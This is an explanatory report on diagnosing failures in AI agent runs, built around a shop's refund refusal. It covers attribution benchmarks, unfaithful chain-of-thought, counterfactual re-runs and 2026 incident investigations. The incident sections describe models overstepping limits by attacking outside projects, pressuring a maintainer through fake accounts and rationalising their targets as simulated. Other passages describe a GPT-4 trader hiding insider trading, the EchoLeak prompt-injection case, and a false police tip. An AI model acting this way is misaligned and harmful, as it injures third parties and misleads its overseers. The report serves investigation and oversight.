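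Bakish and colleagues also report that 84% of their answers on the short runs were within three steps of the right one. This is a loose standard, because three steps on either side can cover up to seven steps of a run that averages about nine.

Accuracy falls further as runs get longer. Luo and colleagues tested CoLFA, without giving it the correct answers, on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. It found the right step in 22% to 24% of the runs and was within five steps in 33% to 36%.

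### How reliable are the labels?

A method can also lose points because the benchmark's label is wrong or because the log doesn't support any answer. The logs in Who&When show what agents wrote but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases, developers could not reliably identify the cause from these logs.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude reread 88 of the runs and mark the step where each error first entered. Claude marked the same step as the human label in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. The earlier steps were usually a plan or list of facts that already contained the wrong assumption, which the human-labelled step then acted on. No person checked a sample of Claude's labels, so the comparison can't establish which label is right where the two differ.

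A text search gave firmer evidence of a problem with the human labels. In 26 of the 58 long runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human labelers blamed a different agent in 21 of those 25 runs, so a method that correctly reported the crash would be marked wrong.

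Wang, Wen and colleagues also found that in 68 of 95 failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. A careful reader could use such contradictions to find the mistake. The refund trace contains none, because every step after the search agrees with the 30-day limit.

### How much does the record limit the answer?

Zhu and Pu (2026) measured the effect of the record itself in *TelemetrySuffBench*. They planted a fault in each run they generated, so they knew exactly where the fault began. They then showed models different parts of the same record.

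In each run, a chain of components must update a particular record, such as an order. One component selects a label for the record, a later step looks up what the label refers to, a tool makes the update, and a final check compares the result with the task. To create a fault, Zhu and Pu made one component select a valid label for the wrong record. The lookup and the update still work, so only the final check reports a mismatch. Something similar would happen at the shop if an early step requested last year's refund policy and the search correctly returned it.

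The benchmark has 312 runs, of which 96 have no fault and 216 have one. The faulty runs form 108 matched pairs. Both runs in a pair have the same task, the same wrong update and the same failed check, but a different component chose the wrong label in each.

Five models read each run in several versions. The detection score below is F1, which combines the share of failures a model detects with the share of the failures it reports that are real.

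| Version of the record | Detection score | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.3% to 100% | 33.8% to 97.2% |
| Content blanked out | 78.9% to 100% | At most 0.5% |
| Metadata, including tool names and arguments | 99.5% to 100% | At most 0.5% |
| Fields in two standard formats, OpenTelemetry and OpenInference | 99.5% to 100% | At most 0.5% |
| Only the order, types, statuses and links of steps | 82.7% to 100% | 0% |

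With the full record, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found the right step in 97.2% of faulty runs, GPT-5.5 in 90.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 84.7% and Qwen 3.7 Max in 33.8%. With the metadata or standard-format versions, about 98% to 99% of answers named the step that updated the wrong record. The damage became visible at that step, but the update tool had only executed the instructions it received.

Detection stayed near perfect because these versions still showed that something had failed at the end. The refund trace has no such signal, so a reader with only the standard fields would probably miss the failure.

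Zhu and Pu next hid particular kinds of information, using 144 of the faulty runs:

| What the models saw | Right step |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40.3% to 100% |
| Everything except the labels that components chose | 0% |
| Everything except what each label referred to | 9.0% to 66.0% |
| Everything except tool inputs, results and changes of state | 81.2% to 100% |
| Only who acted, the chosen labels, what they referred to and the final comparison | 86.1% to 100% |
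| Only tool activity, the final comparison and statuses | 0% |

Zhu and Pu call the chosen labels decision content. Without them, no model found any origins. More text didn't always help. Qwen 3.7 Max found at least 81.2% of origins when the tool activity was hidden, but only 40.3% when given the full trace, probably because the later steps drew its attention away from the cause.

For the refund, the equivalent information would be the policy that the search selected, that policy's version and dates, and the text that the deciding step received. A record of every later database write would not replace this information.

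The exact percentages apply only to this kind of fault, because Zhu and Pu designed the main benchmark around one mechanism, a wrong label that takes effect later and whose origin is visible only in the decision content. A second, much smaller test used 25 faults with a different mechanism, in which a component accepts evidence it should have questioned. GPT-5.6 Sol located 23 of them with the full record and none without the decision content.

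The standard-format result shows the danger of relying on a minimal export. It doesn't show that the standards can't carry the evidence, because Zhu and Pu included only a conservative set of general fields, the same ones for both formats. A team that turned on OpenTelemetry's opt-in content fields would have a much fuller record.

### When the right answer is "cannot tell"

After Zhu and Pu hid the chosen labels, the two runs in each pair looked identical to the models, even though different components had caused the failures. Anyone who blames the same component for both runs can be right about at most one, and only by luck. The correct answer for both is that the record doesn't identify the cause.

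This also affects how to read the zero in the table. Even the best guessing strategy would average no more than 50% there, and a model that declined to answer would score zero. In 98.1% of cases, though, the models did answer, naming the later step that looked up the label.

In a separate test with 72 pairs, Zhu and Pu told the models to answer "insufficient evidence" when the record didn't identify one origin. No model named a step when the ambiguous record contained very little, but the models behaved very differently when it was detailed but still ambiguous. They also tried a stricter instruction to rule out the alternative origins before answering.

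| Model | Named a step without enough evidence | With the stricter instruction | Declined although the evidence was sufficient | With the stricter instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

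The stricter instruction helped three models, although GPT-5.6 Sol then declined a third of the cases it could have answered. The other two models named a step every time, so the shop could not tell from a confident answer by either one whether its trace contained enough evidence.

The shop could easily face this problem with content capture off. A refusal caused by an outdated policy could leave the same record as one where the search found the right policy but the model misread it. These errors need different fixes, so a reviewer with only that record should write "cannot tell" and ask for the missing text to be captured in future.

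Before relying on an AI model to locate errors, the shop could take traces where it already knows what caused the error, remove the policy text, and see whether the model still names a step as the cause.

### Does a full record help with natural failures?

Chen and colleagues tested this on TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. It records each component's inputs as well as its outputs, along with the system's configuration. The best of their methods that only read the trace found the right step in 30% of runs with the full record and 17% with outputs alone. The paper's headline gain of 76% is the relative increase between these figures, a difference of 13 percentage points.

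Hiding only the inputs reduced accuracy the most, to 19%, while hiding only the configuration and other background reduced it to 23%. This supports keeping the exact text the model received, since a reader can't otherwise tell whether a component made a mistake or inherited one.

These figures come from tests in which the model also had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy with the full record fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. For a refund, the policy in force that day would serve the same purpose as the correct answer. Letting the method re-run steps as well raised accuracy to 33.3%.

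Zhu and Pu gave their five models 218 of the same runs. The models found the right step in 9.6% to 24.3% of them with the text included and never found it with the text blanked out. They again needed the text, but usually failed even with it. Accuracy may be lower than the 97.2% on planted faults partly because Zhu and Pu cut long inputs to 3,000 characters. The labels are also less certain than those for planted faults. In the first round of labelling TraceElephant, agreement about the step, corrected for chance, was 0.64 out of 1.

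The position of the mistake also matters. In Magentic-One runs, Chen and colleagues' method found 52% of the deciding steps that occurred in the last third of the run, but only 8% of those in the first third. An early planning error may have no visible effect until much later, when many other steps also look suspicious.

A list of candidates can be more useful than a single answer. On one system's runs in TraceElephant, which average about 20 model calls, Jin and colleagues' method ranked the right step first 35.7% of the time and in its top five 78.0% of the time. A reviewer could read those five steps first, but in more than a fifth of runs the right step would not be among them.

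### Checking steps against rules

AgentRx, a system by Barke and colleagues, checks each step against explicit rules. It derives these from descriptions of the tools, any company policy, and what has happened so far in the run. For example, if an agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirts are available, one rule checks that number against a count of the shirts in the tool's response. A language model then reads the trace with a list of the broken rules and the evidence for each.

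The benchmark began with 115 labelled failures and now has 170. For each kind of run, the table compares the most accurate version of AgentRx with a model given only the trace and a list of failure categories.

| Kind of run | Failed runs | Right step, model alone | Right step, best AgentRx version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud service incidents | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
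| Magentic-One web and file tasks | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from earlier benchmarks | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The retail runs are the closest to the shop's work, and on those the best version was wrong more often than right. Scores on cloud incidents are high largely because the runs are short, with half having three steps or fewer. Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over an adapted version of the Who&When method. The gains over the plain model are between 2 and 13 points, and these are probably somewhat overstated because the best version differs between kinds of run.

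Checking a trace for broken rules can also identify the wrong step. In one run, the agent in charge planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it hadn't. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety block much later in the run, which did occur but wasn't the cause.

If AgentRx were given the current policy, which any reviewer would need, the refund error would break a rule based on the shop's definition of a superseded policy.

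### Comparing a failed run with a good one

A fault may be easier to spot when the run is compared with a fault-free one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested this with AgentChaosBench, which has 250 runs with planted faults and 25 without. Each faulty run is matched with a fault-free run of the same task. The ten types of fault include slow tools, corrupted results, requests sent to the wrong agent, and a safety check that wrongly lets a request through.

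Given only the faulty run, the best model named the right type of fault 24.8% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It named the right component 31% of the time and got both right 22% of the time. Models were also poor at detecting some faults. For example, they usually mistook a run with a bypassed safety check for a normal one, because the record showed an ordinary "pass".

Zhang, Li and colleagues then gave three small models the fault-free run as well. This increased how often the right fault was among the models' top three guesses by 4 to 11 percentage points. The largest model improved by 55 points on runs where a tool returned far too much text and by 35 points on runs where a tool was slow, since size and delay are easy to compare between the two runs.

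The comparison didn't help with bypassed safety checks, because the good run also showed a "pass". It made results slightly worse for corrupted output, where the false text looked as plausible as the true text.

The refund error is of this last kind, so the shop would have to choose its comparison carefully. If it compared the 34-day refusal with a refund that the workflow correctly approved after 20 days, both traces could show the same 30-day policy, and the search would look normal. Comparing the refusal with a case in which the search had returned the 45-day policy would reveal the difference.

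## Do the system's stated reasons explain its decision, and can a re-run test them?

In span 4 of the refund trace, the model wrote "Refuse: 34 days exceeds 30", and the email cited the same limit. Reviewers have to test this stated reason because it is also output from the system under review. If they could trust such statements, they could find the cause of most decisions in seconds.

### How can a stated reason mislead?

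A model's stated reasons can leave out something that influenced its decision. Suppose the shop's model is stricter with rude customers but always cites a time limit when it refuses. A reviewer who read only the stated reasons would not discover the effect of rudeness.

A model can also give a reason after the fact. Language models write their output in order, so in "Refuse: 34 days exceeds 30" the written comparison came after the verdict and cannot have influenced it. The model may have compared the numbers internally before it wrote "Refuse", or it may have been likely to refuse anyway and then written a plausible justification. The text would look the same in both cases. Asking for the comparison first would let it influence the verdict, but wouldn't prove that it did.

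Training can widen the gap between a model's stated reasons and how it decided. Ren and colleagues point out that some trading models are rewarded for well-structured reasoning, which shapes the text and makes it a poor record of the decision process.

### What have experiments found?

Researchers test for omissions in a model's stated reasons by adding an influence, such as a hint in the question, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) was an early study of this kind on models that write out their reasoning before answering.

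A model may mention some kinds of influence on its answer and omit others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave the model DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A reviewer therefore can't treat an input's absence from the stated reasons as evidence that it had no effect.

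*Lie to Me* also describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who altered the reasoning itself. They cut it short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after someone corrupts its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that text.

The final explanation may also differ from the reasoning before it, as *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) discusses. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 played a pressured stock trader who learned inside information. In most runs it traded on the information, and it usually hid this from its manager. An auditor who relied on the report to the manager would have accepted a false account.

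In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked a software project run by someone unconnected with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation with several models. In some runs, a model continued the attack, and its reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of those runs, depending on the model. Yet when asked directly, most of these models consistently said that the attack would harm a real person.

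Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models whether the project's maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the answers. In the most common kind, the models cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, but many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Careless mistakes should occur in both directions, so the researchers suspect that the models were fitting their arguments to the conclusion.

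A reviewer could use the same check on the shop's refusals. If the model sometimes miscounts days and the errors always point towards refusing, the count may be a justification for a decision the model would have made anyway.

### When is written reasoning informative?

The case for reading it is strongest when a task is too hard to do without writing. A model can compare 34 with 30 without writing anything down. If it has to combine eight deliveries, three partial refunds and a currency conversion, it may need the intermediate results on the page, and a reviewer can then check each one. An omission is also harder to sustain when the hidden influence itself requires several steps of work. In 2025 Von Arx, Deng and colleagues took this side of the debate in a post for the evaluation group METR, titled *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. (CoT stands for chain of thought,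 the reasoning a model writes before it answers.)

The AISI investigation also supports looking at stated reasons. In a separate test with 100 simulated hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, so a count of delivered attacks would make them look equally safe. But when Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's mostly described practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5 might well attack if those obstacles were removed. Its actions also gave some warning, since it sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders, which Opus 5.5 never did, but its reasoning adds a possible explanation of why it stopped there.

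That suspicion still needs a test. Newer Anthropic models more often recognised the challenges as tests of their behaviour, which may partly explain Opus 5.5's better record. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify the reasoning they relied on, but they call it crucial because they could not have understood the incident at all without it. Stated reasoning is a good source of explanations to test, even where it is poor evidence that they are true.

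### Which evidence is stronger?

Ren and colleagues rank evidence about an AI agent roughly as an auditor would, from the agent's own account up to confirmation by outsiders. Applied to the refund, from weakest to strongest, the ranking looks like this:

| Kind of evidence | Example from the refund | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | "Refuse: 34 days exceeds 30" | Whether the limit really decided the outcome |
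| Internal records | The policy text in the model's input | Whether another policy would have changed the outcome |
| Re-performance and stress tests | The decision run again with each policy | What happened inside the original run |
| Model inspection | The model's internal activity as it reads the policy | Whether the shop actually withheld the money |
| External confirmation | The bank's record that no refund was paid | Why the workflow refused |

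Three properties determine how evidence ranks: whether somebody declared, observed or inferred it; whether it rests on observation alone, a check against a rule, or an experiment; and how well it is protected from change. A log that the agent can rewrite counts as the agent's own account, however detailed it is.

Internal records also have to be complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident to the three the company had already disclosed, because the company's first search had missed some transcripts.

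The ranking orders evidence by independence, so a source can rank high without being relevant. The bank's record is at the top because neither the model nor the shop controls it, but it contains nothing about the policy. Model inspection ranks above re-runs, but it requires access to the model's internals or the probabilities it assigns to words, and a shop that rents its model from a vendor may have neither. A re-run is usually the most useful evidence the shop can produce itself about why the workflow refused.

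### How to re-run a case

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should run the same agent from the same point with only that thing changed.

Reading finished runs can mislead. In one collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful ones arrived through the responses of online services. But about 84.6% of the test tasks that could be classified delivered the attack that way, so the first figure mostly reflects how the tests were built and is weak evidence that such responses are especially dangerous.

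For the refund, the shop would proceed as follows:

1. Restore everything the decision step received, including the instructions, settings, memory and date, and use the model version recorded in the trace.
2. Freeze the tool results, so that a request for the policy or the delivery date returns the recorded answer instead of a new one.
3. Block real actions. Otherwise 50 re-runs could send the customer 50 emails.
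4. Run the unchanged case many times and check that it usually ends as the original did.
5. Change one thing and run it the same number of times.

*AgentCheck* (2026) describes software for the second and fifth steps. It sits between an agent and its tools, records each call, and can change a response before the agent receives it. Across five configurations, agents passed 92% of tests in which a tool malfunctioned but only about 48% of those in which the tool returned poor-quality data. An outdated policy is an example of poor-quality data.

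The change can be very small. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues, who moved a wrong claim from the model's own earlier thoughts to a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The claim's wording stayed identical, but models explicitly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Few people would guess from a model's stated reasoning that the labeled source of a claim mattered so much.

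### What would the refund re-runs show?

Suppose two people at the shop disagree about the refusal. One blames the outdated policy. The other thinks the model misread the delivery date, which the order record gives in an awkward format. The shop runs the decision step 50 times in each of three versions, with these invented results:

| What the model received | Refusals in 50 runs | 95% interval for the refusal rate |
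|---|---|---|
| Old policy, as in the original run | 47 | 84% to 98% |
| Current policy | 3 | 2% to 16% |
| Old policy, with the date written more clearly | 46 | 81% to 97% |

The results strongly support the first explanation. Replacing the policy cut the refusal rate by 88 percentage points, plus or minus about 9. Rewriting the date cut it by 2 points, plus or minus about 10, so there is no sign that the date format mattered, but a modest effect is still possible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 94% to 84%, the shop would need about 150 runs of each version.

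The model's stated reason, the 30-day limit, also passes this test, because changing the limit changed the outcome. If the model had still refused 45 times out of 50 under the current policy, the limit could not have been the main reason, however often it appeared in the model's explanations.

The three refusals under the current policy deserve a separate review. The customer was entitled to the money in all three runs, so the system might still wrongly refuse about 6% of similar requests after the search is repaired.

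These results describe a tendency across runs, but the original refusal was a single run, and nobody can repeat it exactly to find out how it would have ended under the current policy. At most 3 runs in 50 would refuse under both policies, so if the rates are accurate, at least 44 of every 47 refusals under the old policy depended on that policy. The original refusal was therefore very probably one of these, but it could have been one that would have happened under the current policy too.

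The re-runs also start after the search, so they can't show why the search returned the old document. To find out, the shop would have to re-run the search, perhaps with and without a filter that limits results to policies in force.

### What can go wrong with a re-run?

A model's output can vary even when its inputs are identical. Ren and colleagues report that *Replayable Financial Agents* re-ran agents more than 4,700 times on three finance tasks without changing the inputs. The most capable models were 50% to 96% repeatable. Small models were nearly perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate, so an agent that always gives the same answer may be wrong every time.

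Because of this variation, a single re-run is almost useless as evidence. With the counts above, the unchanged refund case ends in approval 6% of the time. A reviewer who changed the date format, re-ran the case once and got an approval might conclude that the format was the cause, when the approval could have been due to chance. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact repetition may be impossible with vendor-hosted models.

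Re-runs can also agree with one another and still differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test environment at 24 points and restored five copies of each. Tools in this environment failed at random, and a fixed program made the decisions, so no language model could add variation. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed. When the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

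None of these differences changed the final result in their test, so the practical effect is unknown. At the shop, a similar omission could reverse the conclusion. Suppose the decision step counts the days since delivery from today's date. If the shop re-ran the case a month later without restoring the original date, the count would be about 64 days and the model would refuse under either policy. All 100 runs would end in refusal, wrongly suggesting that the policy didn't matter. To catch the error, the shop would have to compare the unchanged runs with the original by number of days as well as by outcome, since both end in refusal.

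A vendor may update or withdraw the model. The shop could re-run the case on the successor, but that would test a different system. If the successor also refused 47 times out of 50 with the old policy, the shop would have some reason to think the two models behave similarly on this case. If it didn't, the shop would learn little about the original from the re-runs.

Outside systems also change, and frozen tool results solve this only for calls that the original run made. Once the model receives the current policy and approves the refund, it may call the payment system, which the original run never did. There is no recorded answer for that call, so somebody has to supply a realistic one. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replace one step of a failed run and work out what would follow. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, their system re-executes the later steps where it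 can and predicts them where it can't. The result is weaker evidence when the ending is predicted rather than executed.

### Which methods find causes by altering runs?

Re-runs can also search for the deciding step when nobody has an explanation yet. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, used re-runs to label training data automatically. A model that knew the correct answer went through each failed run from the start. At each step it proposed a small correction, without giving away the full solution, and the system simulated the rest of the run again. They labelled the first step whose correction led to success as the deciding step. They also damaged one step of a successful run, so if the run then failed, they already knew which step was at fault.

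This produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six agent systems, which were used to train a small model to find deciding steps by reading. On the long runs in Who&When, the benchmark described in the previous section, the model found the right step 20.7% of the time without the correct answers, compared with 19.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 58 long runs, that is a difference of one run. On the short runs, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better, with 38.8% against 37.3%. Newer methods have outperformed both models.

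The labels can be wrong because the published procedure attributes a failure to a step after just one successful re-run. Suppose an unchanged failed run would succeed 10% of the time if run again. Even if the first ten corrections had no effect, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them appeared to work, and the procedure would wrongly attribute the failure to that step. Running each version several times, including the unchanged one, would reduce this risk.

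According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *Who&When Pro*, a later benchmark, also criticizes regenerating a whole run because this can change the steps before the correction, so the two runs may differ in more than the correction. *Who&When Pro* instead replays the earlier steps exactly and then inserts a single error, a method that produced 12,326 labels.

REFLECT, a method by Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), starts with a diagnosis and tests it. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe it, the method returns to a recorded point in the conversation, adds a message that would repair the suspected error, and runs the agent again. It also uses two controls, a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step. These matter because any extra message might make an agent more careful. If "please continue" corrected the refund decision as often as "the current limit is 45 days", the shop couldn't conclude that stating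 the correct limit had made the difference.

REFLECT ran its repairs at temperature 0 and its controls at 0.2, so the two groups differ in temperature as well as in the message. Lin, Wang and colleagues also don't report how closely their restored runs match the originals.

*DoVer* (2025) also treats a diagnosis as a hypothesis, and tests it by editing a plan or message and resuming the run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) most closely resembles the refund experiment. It keeps the actions before a chosen step, reruns that step and everything after it many times, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. So far its developer has validated it only on artificial examples with known causes.

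### Did Mythos 5 attack because it thought its target was simulated?

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) used re-runs to test an explanation of a real attack by Mythos 5, which submitted malicious code to the software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas". That suggested the fairly reassuring explanation that it attacked because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

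Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the run just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the older part of a run with a summary, and the researchers inserted as many as 16 clarifications into this summary. These stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They ran the case 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Another AI system simulated the tools' responses so that nothing could reach the outside world. Separately, they stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the maintainer.

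With about four clarifications, the model began to answer, more often than not, that the attack was outside the task and would harm a real person. But its behaviour did not change, and with all 16 clarifications it still continued the attack in all 25 runs.

The missing facts about the maintainer therefore can't explain the attack. The model probably wasn't ignoring the edited summary, because attacks fell to 3 in 25 when the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". It is still troubling that an explicit prohibition failed 12% of the time, although a developer would normally put such a rule in the main instructions.

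The attack's actual cause is less certain. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish its task, and suspect that training rewarded this. They call their evidence for the training explanation indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. Even after reading the clarifications, the model sometimes called the maintainer simulated, so the experiment controlled what the model was told but not necessarily what it treated as true while working.

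The replay also wasn't an exact copy of the original, because Järviniemi and colleagues replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones in every version, including the one without clarifications.

The starting point also limits what the replay can show. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only 9 of the 43 original test runs. The replay began after the model had prepared its malicious code. It shows that learning the truth at that point didn't stop the attack, but explaining why the model chose that route would require re-runs from an earlier step.

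## What have reconstructions of real incidents shown?

The shop needs one trace and some re-runs to explain the 34-day refusal. In 2026, investigators had to explain incidents that involved up to 1,200 AI agents or were hidden among hundreds of millions of transcripts (full records of what a model read, wrote and did). Most of these incidents happened while companies were testing models or using them internally, often with the usual safeguards switched off. They show how well reconstruction works at a large scale, but not how often systems mishandle ordinary customers' cases.

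### What does an investigator need?

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. They look for causes of three kinds:

- *System factors* are in place before the run starts, such as the training data, the standing instructions or the code around the model.
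- *Contextual factors* come from the particular task, the tools and the information the agent meets.
- *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent notices inputs, interprets them, chooses an action or carries it out. The term describes behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind.

In the refund case, the search did not limit its results to policies in force, which was a system factor, and it returned an old policy, which was a contextual factor. The model made no cognitive error, so an investigator who looked only for a mistake by the model would find nothing.

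To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the inputs and outputs of every component, including the code around the model. They also ask for a history of changes to the system, access to the same version for re-runs, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. They propose that companies keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer where agents do riskier work such as handling money.

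Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the problem. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway, two failures that call for different fixes.

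### Anthropic's incomplete search

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model had broken into an outside organisation's systems. The models had been instructed that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic reached before publishing had not noticed the break-ins.

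Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored some high-risk tests but had generally run automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Random sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. A 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

The July review was also incomplete. To work quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August while assembling transcripts for the evaluation group METR to examine. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked an outside organisation.

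The fourth incident was not in the first 141,006 transcripts, so Anthropic could not have found it by reading them more carefully. The shop would have the same problem if it counted refusals based on the old policy but some of its traces were in a second archive that nobody searched. The count would be too low, and nothing in the results would reveal it. The shop should start from a separate list, such as the refund requests in its order database, and check that each one has a trace.

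After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that passed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

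Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, but four is a small sample. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from environments built by the same outside partner, so the scan could detect that kind of incident better than others. If an agent did damage without leaving any sign of internet access, its transcript would not have reached the second stage.

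### A false police tip

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before doing so.

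A search for errors would probably miss both cases, since a successful form submission is a normal result. A reviewer would have to ask whether the action could affect real people. The shop could make this easier by marking every step that sends something outside the workflow, such as an email or a payment, and sampling those steps separately.

If the shop deleted messages after 30 days, a hold placed when a case came to light after 81 days would also be too late to save that case's messages.

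Anthropic had published the results of its wide scan before it told the police about the tip. A false tip is much less severe than a break-in, so the tip doesn't contradict the finding of no other incidents of "similar or worse severity". But a reader could easily have taken that phrase to mean there were no other incidents at all.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure means the model itself behaves in ways its developers don't want. The main evidence was the models' written reasoning, which often described the internet as a simulation.

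By 31 August, Anthropic also blamed the models. Its preliminary view was that they had interpreted evidence in a way that let them continue, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, Anthropic confirmed both problems after a fuller analysis. It regretted making strong claims in July "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The fuller analysis included re-runs from chosen points in the three original incidents, with the evidence altered. Each model responded to something different:

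| Model | Explanation in July | Result of the re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Treated a real software registry as part of the simulation | Stronger hints that the registry was real changed its reasoning but not its actions |
| Internal research model | Recognised that its target was real and stopped | Stopped in only 5.5% of re-runs from the same point |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but continued, sometimes assuming it was part of the exercise | A notice forbidding access cut actions against the company from 69% to 23% of re-runs |

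Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. To test whether the model could recognise a real system, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each tool result from the run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs for only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently during the task.

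In one set of re-runs, adding hints increased how often Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% of runs to about 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment about as often as before. AISI's replay of a different attack by the same model found a similar mismatch between what it wrote and what it did. Anthropic found one message that did change the model's actions, a tool result explicitly stating that the system was live on the public internet. Mythos 5 always abandoned its original route after receiving it, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

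The research model's case shows how misleading a single run can be. In July, Anthropic noted with cautious optimism that the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped by itself. But in 94.5% of re-runs, each covering up to ten further actions, the model carried on. If its chance of stopping stayed at 5.5% for every ten actions, it would have needed about 120 more actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chance would stay constant, and if it didn't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

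This model was also much more likely to stop when it had a legitimate way to do so. When Anthropic changed the instructions to say that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every re-run that started from the point where its intended target went offline. In the fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the harness kept the run going. The shop's workflow needs a working way to pass a request to an employee, and reviewers should check whether the model tried to use it.

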